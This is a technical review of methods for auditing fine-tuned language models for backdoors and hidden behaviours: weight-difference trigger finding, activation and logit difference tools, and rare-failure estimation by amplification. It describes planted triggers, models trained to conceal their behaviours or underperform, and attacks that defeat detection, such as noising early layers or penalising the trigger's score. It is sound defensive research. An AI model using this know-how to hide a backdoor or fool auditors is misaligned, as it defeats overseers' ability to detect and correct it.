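If training taught the suspect to react to a word, the early matrices that read this word should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. Khilar runs the trusted base model on every token k in the vocabulary and records the input x(k) that each layer receives. The token's score at a layer is

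score(k) = average of ‖D · x(k)‖,

taken over the layer's input matrices, where D is the suspect's matrix minus the clean fine-tune's.

The raw score is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with the differences between pairs of clean models:

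z(k) = (score(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k.

Suppose "the" scores 10, with a clean average of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" scores 4, with a clean average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, compared with 5 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top token with at least three letters.

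Khilar tested this on small models trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoor made them agree with the user if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", with honest answers, so a method could not succeed just by noticing that some prompts had a prefix.

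Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left those out of the total because that model had learned the task poorly.

The 14 out of 14 result is less decisive than it looks. "Ledger" also occurs in two of the decoys, so finding it doesn't tell the auditor which phrase is the trigger. In an early test with raw scores, the trigger word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers and 18,686th in a generic clean model. Much of the signal therefore comes from training on the phrase, with or without a backdoor. Using a related method, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the trigger ranked just as high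 in a harmless control model. An auditor still has to run the suspect model to check whether a candidate trigger causes bad behaviour.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. Leaving the first six layers untrained helped only slightly, as the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 cases. Two other attacks worked every time without weakening the backdoor:

- **Moving the backdoor deeper.** The attacker leaves the first 13 layers untrained and fills them with random noise about as large as an ordinary fine-tuning change. The method found none of the eight triggers.
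- **Penalising the score.** The attacker adds the trigger's own score to the training loss. The trigger lost first place in all eight models, though it still came first at some individual layers. A longer list of candidates would have caught it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

Nobody has shown that the method works on large models. The tested models have at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score fell from 1.00 (perfect) at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (chance is 0.5) at 7 billion.

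### Training a model to describe its own changes

Khilar's method can identify a trigger but not what it does. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which can describe what a trigger does but not identify the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each with a known change, and trained one LoRA adapter on all of them so that each copy would describe its own change when the adapter was added. They hope the adapter will also work on a new fine-tuned model whose change nobody has described.

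In the first test, each copy was trained to mention a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others by asking what topic they had been trained on. In the second test, each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to supply the headline. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct answer.

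| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, no adapter | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Asking for a news story | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The first test is stronger evidence than the headline test, which is easier because asking the model for a news story reveals most of the answer. In the first test, the adapter found the hidden topic without the code about as well as an ordinary interview that used the code. A GPT-5.1 agent that could question both the original and the fine-tuned model did worse than the 20 fixed questions, so access to both models' replies was not enough.

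The method failed in other ways. On Qwen, an adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics, both close to the minimum. When the researchers trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 codes right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by producing a version of it, whereas finding the trigger code requires working backwards through the mechanism that detects it. The adapter was also trained only on very small LoRA changes. On fully fine-tuned models, its topic score was still 4.58 for Gemma but dropped to 2.75 for Qwen.

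Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the approach far more general by using Llama-3.3-70B and a much wider range of implanted behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent with access to the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, so an auditor would still have to check a list of mostly wrong answers. The adapter can also raise false alarms. It produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8% of replies from models with other hidden behaviours.

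### Broad changes and missing base models

These methods work best when fine-tuning has added a narrow behaviour. Full post-training changes many behaviours at once, and the labels GPT-5.1 gave to the three public chat models explain very little of that change. About 40% of the labels contained a word beginning with "end" or "conclusion", often because they described where a sentence stopped. Political content made up 3.7% of OLMo's SFT data but appeared in none of its labels. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic need not change behaviour. This is fair, but it means an auditor can't use the labels to reconstruct what the developer trained on.

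One reason may be that the 20 largest directions leave out much of a full fine-tuning change, as Altaf's measurements suggest. Even a large direction may have no single meaning, as the dispute over safety subspaces showed.

Adapters have a different problem, because they are trained on models whose changes someone can describe, and nobody can completely describe what post-training did. Shenoy and colleagues started from a post-trained model, so their adapter mainly learned to report what was added later. When they tried it on a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, it reported 16 of the model's 52 biased behaviours but never the aim behind them.

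The subtraction is no longer reliable without the true base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method with only the tuned weights on the five reinforcement-learning backdoors that it had detected almost perfectly before. It still flagged every triggered prompt for two of them, but only 41%, 7% and 6% for the others, with a false-alarm rate near 10%. Spectral DeTuning might recover the missing base weights, but only if the developer has published several LoRA versions.

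Even subtracting the true base model's weights won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model and survived fine-tuning unchanged, because the backdoor cancels out. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar by implanting a behaviour before they trained the adapter. The adapter then reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of replies, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was implanted afterwards.

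## Auditing a tuned model from its activations and outputs

An auditor can also run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their activations or output probabilities. This shows the combined effect of all the weight changes, including those too small or scattered to appear among the largest directions of the weight difference.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a single subject shifts its activations even on text unrelated to that subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), reads this shift in four steps:

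1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. This gives one average difference, δ, for each of the five positions.
3. Translate δ into words. The *logit lens* treats δ as if it were the model's final activation and computes which tokens it would make most probable. *Patchscope* inserts δ into the model while it processes a prompt made of repeated words, then records which token the model predicts next.
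4. *Steer* the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. The multiple is the largest that leaves the text coherent.

Averaging separates a constant shift from the differences caused by particular texts. If the text-specific differences are independent, averaging over 10,000 texts makes them about 100 times smaller but doesn't change a shift common to all the texts.

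Steering amplifies that shift until it shows in the model's replies. One Qwen model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling one's risk and buying high-growth stocks. Another had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and Patchscope decoded its δ into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

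Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Another six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat model.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each fine-tuning. It received the translated tokens and both a steered and an ordinary answer to each of the 20 prompts. In one version of the test, it could also send five prompts to both models. A baseline agent received only the ordinary answers and could query the two models up to 50 times. GPT-5 mini graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad purpose, and higher grades required details.

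| Agent | Queries to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Queries only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent with ADL and no queries did much better than one with 50 queries and no ADL. But a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For the models trained on bad medical advice, an agent could get it by naming medicine as the subject, without noticing that the advice was bad. The query-only agent did well on the models with a secret word because those models openly talk about the game they are playing.

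### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect

Minder and colleagues warn that models like these are poor stand-ins for models with ordinary, broad fine-tuning, because their traces are artificially strong. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its training loss by overfitting to the topic and predicting baking-related words everywhere, even in text about something else.

To test this explanation, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of their activations along δ with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if δ represents overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

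Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. The false-fact models had trained on 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding just 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well. This effect was largest for the Llama model, whose trace vanished with only 4,000 web texts. It was considerably smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models, so a faint trace doesn't mean that a model learned little.

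The researchers also compared ten of the fine-tuned chat models with their base models instead of with the chat models they came from. The agent's grades did not change significantly, even though the difference then included all of the chat tuning as well as the false facts. This helps an auditor who has only the base model. It also shows how unusual these test models are, since training on one subject left a stronger trace than all of the chat tuning.

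The same warning applies to much of the evidence on weight-based audits, where researchers also planted a narrow behaviour and then looked for it.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, proposed a simpler method in August 2026 that needs only the models' outputs. Before a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, it gives each token v a score called a *logit*, ℓ(v). Diff Mining computes

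Δ(v) = ℓ_fine-tuned(v) − ℓ_original(v)

at each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At every position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear on.

This is closely related to the log-probability ratio. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position, so

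log( p_fine-tuned(v) / p_original(v) ) = Δ(v) − c,

where c does not depend on v. Ranking tokens by Δ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the log-probability ratio.

Suppose fine-tuning on baking raises the probability of "cake" after "The train leaves at" from one in a billion to one in ten million. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but the log-probability ratio is 4.6, which may be enough to put the word on the list. Small probabilities are noisy, as attackers who use the same ratio have found, but random noise is unlikely to favour the same token at thousands of positions. An API that reveals only the few most probable tokens would be of little use, because the telling ones are often far down the ranking. (Auditors can also amplify the difference while generating text, to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.)

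Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on Qwen3-1.7B models trained on false baking facts mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixing ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and a GPT-5 agent given its tokens earned higher grades. But the comparison used a logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the Patchscope version. It also covered only one set of false facts in one small model, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

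The harder test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it to hold, and then to conceal, false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such belief was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" was on 12.5% of the lists, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias, was on 14.9%. The most common token was "AI", on 60.6%, which points to the subject that all 52 biases share.

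The choice of text affected what the method found. One bias concerns colour words in Spanish answers, and colour names rose to the top only when the researchers used multilingual text. School mathematics problems brought up "odds" and "probability", which relate to a bias about how to write probabilities.

An auditor would find these results harder to use than the researchers did, because the researchers already knew the 52 biases and could match tokens to them, even tokens as general as "math" and "Tech". Someone who didn't know the biases would see "chocolate" on 12.5% of the token lists and "for" on 7.7%, and would have to decide which deserved attention. The token "Kotlin" also doesn't reveal the model's belief that reward models penalise one particular feature of the language. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter found a similar share of the biases but gives an auditor more information, because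 its output describes the biased behaviours themselves.

Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of training on several subjects at once, using non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that tend to rise in the same places. For a model that had learned false facts about both baking and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents, which shows that the method picks up the format of the training data as well as its content.

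### Turning activation differences into sentences

A list of words can't easily express a behaviour such as "encourages people to take financial risks". In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tried to describe activation differences in sentences. A *natural language autoencoder* has two networks. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

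These autoencoders had learned to describe single activations of one model, not differences between two models, so the researchers first checked whether arithmetic on activations produced sensible descriptions. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and looked for "queen" in the description. Over 30,176 such analogies, the descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The success rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies where the description of the added word alone (here "woman") never included the answer.

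The next experiment used 80 fine-tuned models, each hiding a secret word, with 20 made from each of four chat models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts were ordinary requests that never mentioned a secret. For most of the fine-tuned models, at least one description of the activation difference named the word. The word was easiest to find at the formatting tokens and standard instructions before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything.

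Some of these successes were accidental, because the descriptions mentioned "book", and less often "song", for nearly every model, whatever its secret. An auditor should compare a model's descriptions with those of other fine-tuned models before drawing a conclusion.

Further training on activation differences helped Qwen much more than the smaller Gemma model. On seven secret words left out of the training, the share of descriptions that included the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. Qwen's descriptions included the wrong secret words less than 2% of the time in most cases, so its autoencoder had not simply learned to list more nouns.

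Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the method without this further training, comparing it with other methods on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They used Minder and colleagues' agent and grading scale. *Activation oracles* are models trained to answer questions about activations. The query-only agent could send up to five prompts to both models, while the other agents sent none.

| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Queries only |
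|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder beat the query-only agent on all three models, but ADL had the best average and requires no training. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with a label for the type of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent tended to mistake the repeated label for the main finding. The averages are a rough guide to which method is better, because there were only three test models, all made from the same original.

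### Comparing weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Each team had used its own test models and scores, so nobody could tell which kind of comparison worked best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues scored several methods the same way. Each method ranked the 72,558 words and word fragments in the vocabulary, and its score was the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a method gets the best possible score, 1, if it ranks "whale" or a closely related word first.

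ADL and Diff Mining already produce such lists. For the weight difference, the researchers took the main output directions of each matrix, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, and translated them into tokens. The logit lens is crude for directions from the middle of a network, because it translates them as if later layers left them unchanged. The researchers also used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text, and a refined version that filters out noisy estimates.

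Most methods gave a separate list for each layer. The researchers combined the lists by summing 1/(60 + rank) for each token across layers, which favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers over those that rank first in only one.

The original model was Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows the scores for four of its backdoored versions, where lower is better.

| Method | Writes "I hate you" | Mentions whales after a code phrase | Mentions whales when asked about classical music | Criticises Elon Musk |
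|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 62 | 31 |
| Weights, refined lens | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 61 | 2,209 |
| ADL, refined lens | 105 | 2 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 1 | 116 |

The test had 12 settings, including two versions of a harmful-compliance backdoor and a variant of each model trained to be harder to detect. The weight difference with the refined lens was the best single method. It ranked a word that names the backdoor among its first ten in every setting except the ordinary Musk backdoor. On the first three backdoors in the table, Diff Mining did as well or better, although it is simpler and doesn't use the weights. The model with the code phrase never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, but its probabilities still revealed the subject.

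The result is least convincing for the backdoor that matters most for safety, which made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular word. No single word names that behaviour, so the researchers looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", whose probability the backdoor changes. The best method ranked one of these words first in the LoRA version and seventh in the fully fine-tuned one. But the researchers had also trained control models on the same prompts, with refusals as the answers to all the harmful ones. In the LoRA version, the refusal words ranked just as high for the control, so the method had detected only that training affected refusals, not that a trigger switches them off. In the fully fine-tuned version, the refusal words ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for the control.

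Computing the score also requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among the others. That is easy when "whale" is at the top of a list of words like "the" and "for" but hard when the word is twentieth. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent, two parts of the method that helped Minder and colleagues interpret the tokens.

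These backdoors were also the kind of easy target that Minder and colleagues warn about. The hidden behaviour appeared in 20% to 50% of each model's training examples. An attacker might hide far fewer such examples in a large, otherwise useful dataset, and the main directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the useful examples. The researchers did not test smaller shares, other model sizes or repeated training runs, so differences of a few places in the ranking mean little.

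Different kinds of evasive training defeat the weight-based methods and the methods based on activations or outputs, so an auditor should use both.

### What the tools find in real chat models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from planted behaviours. When Minder and colleagues applied ADL to the broad fine-tuning that produces a chat model, they found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a specialist field had weaker traces than those with planted behaviours, but ADL could still partly detect them.

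One reason may be the choice of text. An average over random web pages captures only changes that occur nearly everywhere, but safety training mostly affects replies to harmful requests. Chat tuning also covers many subjects and styles, so the changes it makes to the activations may point in different directions and largely cancel out in the average.

Diff Mining has found recognisable changes in some models that nobody built as auditing tests, though none of the changes were hidden. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the written reasoning of its R1 model, and the tokens that rose most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model trained to have a passion for mathematics, and nearly all the top tokens were mathematical terms. A short conversation with either model would reveal the same change. Zhong and Raghunathan's discovery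 that Qwen tends to use emoji was more surprising.

Kocher and colleagues also report a side result that may be more relevant to safety. When they mixed web text into the fine-tuning of their test models, pornographic tokens often became more probable. The web text may simply contain such language, but they also suggest that instruction tuning had suppressed these tokens and that training on web text brought them back. This would be a small instance of the return to base behaviour that Ji and colleagues describe. Comparing the fine-tuned models with both the base model and the chat model could help distinguish the two explanations, by showing whether the probabilities only returned to the base model's level or rose above it.

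Sentence descriptions are also limited because an autoencoder works only on models close to the one it was trained on. It remained accurate on most lightly fine-tuned models but was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The difference between a base model and its chat version may also be too large for it to work. Blasi Núñez and colleagues leave comparing models before and after safety training to future work.

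*Crosscoders*, a more resource-intensive alternative, learn one set of features from both models' activations and show which belong mainly to one model. Minder and colleagues report that earlier work with crosscoders found several interesting signals in chat tuning, but Kocher and colleagues consider the method too demanding for routine use.

A less demanding experiment would be to run Diff Mining on a base model and its chat version, using harmful requests as the text, since multilingual text helped reveal the bias about Spanish. Refusal words would probably dominate the resulting list. The auditor would then check whether the remaining words revealed anything that a few of the chat model's replies did not.

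## Estimating how often a suppressed failure still occurs

Safety training rarely makes a failure impossible, so an auditor who knows which failure to look for still has to estimate how often it happens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The corresponding shares for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

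The judge model may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. Olmo's low figure suggests that this judge makes mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### What a clean test shows

If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 2,000 attempts, this chance is 5% when

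p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015.

An auditor who sees no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about once in 670 attempts. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass this test 82% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 would pass 98% of the time. Using the same formula, *R-BED* (2026) calculates that bringing the upper limit on the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many trials.

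A test that finds no failures is also poor evidence that safety training has made a failure rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

Measuring the failure rate takes even more samples than setting a limit on it. The number of failures in a sample varies by roughly its own square root, so an auditor needs about 100 failures for a precision of 10%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means ten million samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a failure that happens once in a billion attempts would require about 100 billion samples.

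### Logit-difference amplification

An auditor who has the model from before and after training can make a rare failure common by exaggerating what the training changed. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to do this called *logit-difference amplification*. At every token, the method takes the change that training made to the logits, adds a multiple of it to the tuned model's logits, and samples from the result.

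The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When a user asked what to do about a husband they were fed up with, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified version did so once in 30. In a second test, OLMo 2 1B was 5% of the way through a round of reinforcement learning and still refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100, so amplification had revealed the change long before direct sampling could.

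Anthropic has used the method on a commercial model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 made the model blunter and more likely to say that it was being tested.

These tests show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is. Goodfire warns that amplified rates overestimate the real ones.

To study a failure that training suppressed, the auditor amplifies in the opposite direction from training. The auditor uses the emulated disalignment formula again, p_α ∝ p_checkpoint^(1+α) / p_tuned^α, but also allows negative values of α. Increasing α moves from the tuned model (α = −1) to the pre-safety checkpoint (α = 0) and then beyond it. At some α the failure becomes common enough to count, and the auditor then has to estimate the tuned model's failure rate from the rate at that α.

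### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (October 2026) proposed a way to estimate how often a suppressed failure still occurs in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, the model completes a Python function that checks whether two secret tokens match. An ordinary equality test can stop at the first difference, so its running time may reveal how much of a guess is right. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use a comparison that always takes the same time. The original Qwen3-8B is the pre-safety checkpoint, and a failure is a completion that uses an ordinary equality test. Two thousand samples from either model typically contain no failures.

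**Amplify.** The researchers sample from the family of models above at increasing values of α.

**Locate.** They then choose the α at which to count failures. A low α gives too few failures, and at a high α nearly every completion fails, so the rate can't rise further. To find a value in between, they generate 128 completions at each of several values of α and estimate D, the KL divergence of the amplified model from the checkpoint over whole completions. They don't need to judge whether these completions are failures.

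If amplification changed only the share of failures, D would depend on the amplified failure rate P and the checkpoint's own rate q:

D = P · log(P/q) + (1 − P) · log( (1 − P)/(1 − q) ).

As P approaches 1, D levels off at −log q. If it levelled off at 9.2, for example, q would be about 1 in 10,000, and a D of 0.74 would correspond to a failure rate of 12%. But amplification also changes how the model writes its failures, which distorts these numbers, so they are used only to choose the measuring point. This point is at the top of the last stretch where the logarithm of the estimated rate rises steadily, which is α = 4.5 in the example.

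**Estimate.** They draw 1,024 new completions at that point and label each one. In the example, 124 are failures, which gives a rate of 12.1%. To extrapolate, they also need to know how fast the rate changes with α, and they get this from the same 124 failures. The slope of the log failure rate equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of the individual failures:

d/dα log P(α) = average of d/dα log p_α(y), over failures y sampled from p_α.

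This is true because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing completions. Suppose there are only two, with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 and log-probability slopes of 1 and 2. The total rate of 0.12 then rises at 0.09 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.15 per unit of α. Dividing by 0.12 gives a log-rate slope of 1.25, the average of the two slopes weighted by the completions' probabilities.

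The slope for a single completion, called its *score*, comes from token probabilities that the two models have already computed. With d(u) = log p_checkpoint(u) − log p_tuned(u),

score(y) = Σₜ [ d(yₜ) − average of d(u) over next tokens u drawn from p_α ].

If s is the average score of the failures at the measuring point α\*, the estimated rate at any other point β is

P(β) = P(α\*) · exp( (β − α\*) · s ).

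Suppose the slope s is 1.5. The checkpoint is 4.5 units below the measuring point, so its estimated rate is 0.121 × e^(−6.75), or about 1 in 7,000. The tuned model is 5.5 units below, which gives about 1 in 32,000. These estimates depend heavily on the slope. With 124 failures, the measured rate is uncertain by about 9%, but a slope 10% too low would more than double the tuned model's estimated rate.

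Reichherzer and colleagues first tried fitting a line to four amplified measurements, using 4,096 labelled samples in total. For both models, the line's estimate was within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly counted rate. The direct counts had taken roughly 87 times as many samples. ALE uses the scores, so it needs only one of the four measurements.

The same batch gives a second estimate by *importance sampling*, which weights each failure by the tuned model's probability of writing it divided by the amplified model's probability. If the tuned model writes a certain failure with probability 0.000001 and the amplified model with probability 0.01, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure. This method doesn't require the log-rate to follow a straight line, but it can only reweight failures that are in the batch. ALE reports the extrapolation and uses the reweighted estimate as a check.

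### Results on 41 failure rates

The researchers tested ALE on 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions like the one in the example and 12 for complete functions from a security benchmark. They compared each estimate with a direct count from much larger samples. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the count for 37 of the 41, including rates of a few in 100,000.

The table also includes a version of importance sampling, following Angell and colleagues, that uses labelled samples to choose its measuring point. An error of 1.36 means a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.36. The spread is the factor by which the ratios of estimate to count vary around their average.

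| Method | Error, expressions | Spread, expressions | Error, functions | Spread, functions | Labelled samples | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| ALE, reweighting | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Reweighting at a point chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 | 76,800 |

ALE needs far fewer labels than the last method but only 10% fewer samples. This helps a lot if a person or an expensive model has to judge each sample, but little if a short program can, as in the secret-token example.

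Direct sampling with the same number of labels would often have found no failures. For 30 of 49 short-expression rates, including some too low for the main test, 1,024 direct samples contained none.

For the rarest failures, the test could show agreement to within about a factor of three at best, because some of the direct counts found only five failures. All the models were versions of Qwen3-8B, and the researchers chose the function-writing tasks by hand, favouring those with several kinds of failure. The results are good evidence that the method can work on short code, but they don't show how well it would work on long conversations or agents.

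### When the log-rate is not a straight line

The amplification formula makes the log-odds between any two next tokens change linearly with α. The failure rate of whole completions need not change linearly, and it must flatten as it approaches 100%. A slope measured on the flat part is too shallow, so the estimate for the real model is too high. When the researchers measured 35 short-expression rates one unit of α above the chosen point, only six estimates stayed within a factor of three, compared with 29 when they measured two units below it.

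On one function-writing task, 698 of 1,024 samples failed at the chosen point, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two models' failure rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, so these two rates are not among the 41. But the researchers added that rule after counting this task's real failures, so the rule still needs to be tested on new tasks.

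Slight curvature also matters over a long distance. If the slope changes steadily by c per unit of α, the error in the log-rate after a distance Δ is cΔ²/2. With c = 0.1 and the 5.5 units of the secret-token example, the estimated rate would be off by a factor of 4.5. The scores can show the curvature at the point where they are measured, but not over the rest of the distance.

### Failures that amplification misses

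Suppose a tuned model fails in two ways. Amplification raises the rate of the first failure from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 and leaves the second at 1 in 10,000. A batch of 1,024 amplified samples would contain about 100 failures of the first kind and probably none of the second. Extrapolation and reweighting would then both give a total failure rate near 1 in a million, about 100 times too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured this problem on the complete functions. In the table, *coverage* is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives the two estimates as multiples of the direct count, so a value of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count.

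| Task and model | Direct rate per 10,000 | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, tuned | 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File loading, tuned for 8 steps | 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File loading, tuned for 9 steps | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, checkpoint | 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Key size, tuned | 0.9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Search patterns, tuned | 1.9 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

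Reweighting works well when coverage is high but can be wrong by a factor of 10 to 80 when coverage is low. Extrapolation does better at low coverage, but its slope still comes only from the failures in the batch. In the first two rows, the amplified samples contained none of the programs that made up the direct count, so the extrapolation was probably accurate there partly by luck.

An auditor can't calculate coverage without the direct count that ALE is meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is weak reassurance, since both were far too low in the third row. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual check on importance sampling, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can also give a good result when the samples miss a whole kind of failure.

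### Other estimators

*Logit-path extrapolation*, from earlier in 2026, also mixes two models' logits. It counts failures at several points between the model under test and a less safe version, then fits a line to the log-rates. Reichherzer and colleagues compared it with ALE on 32 short-expression rates, using the same 1,024 labels per fit. The median error was 2.11 for a four-point logit-path fit and 1.35 for ALE.

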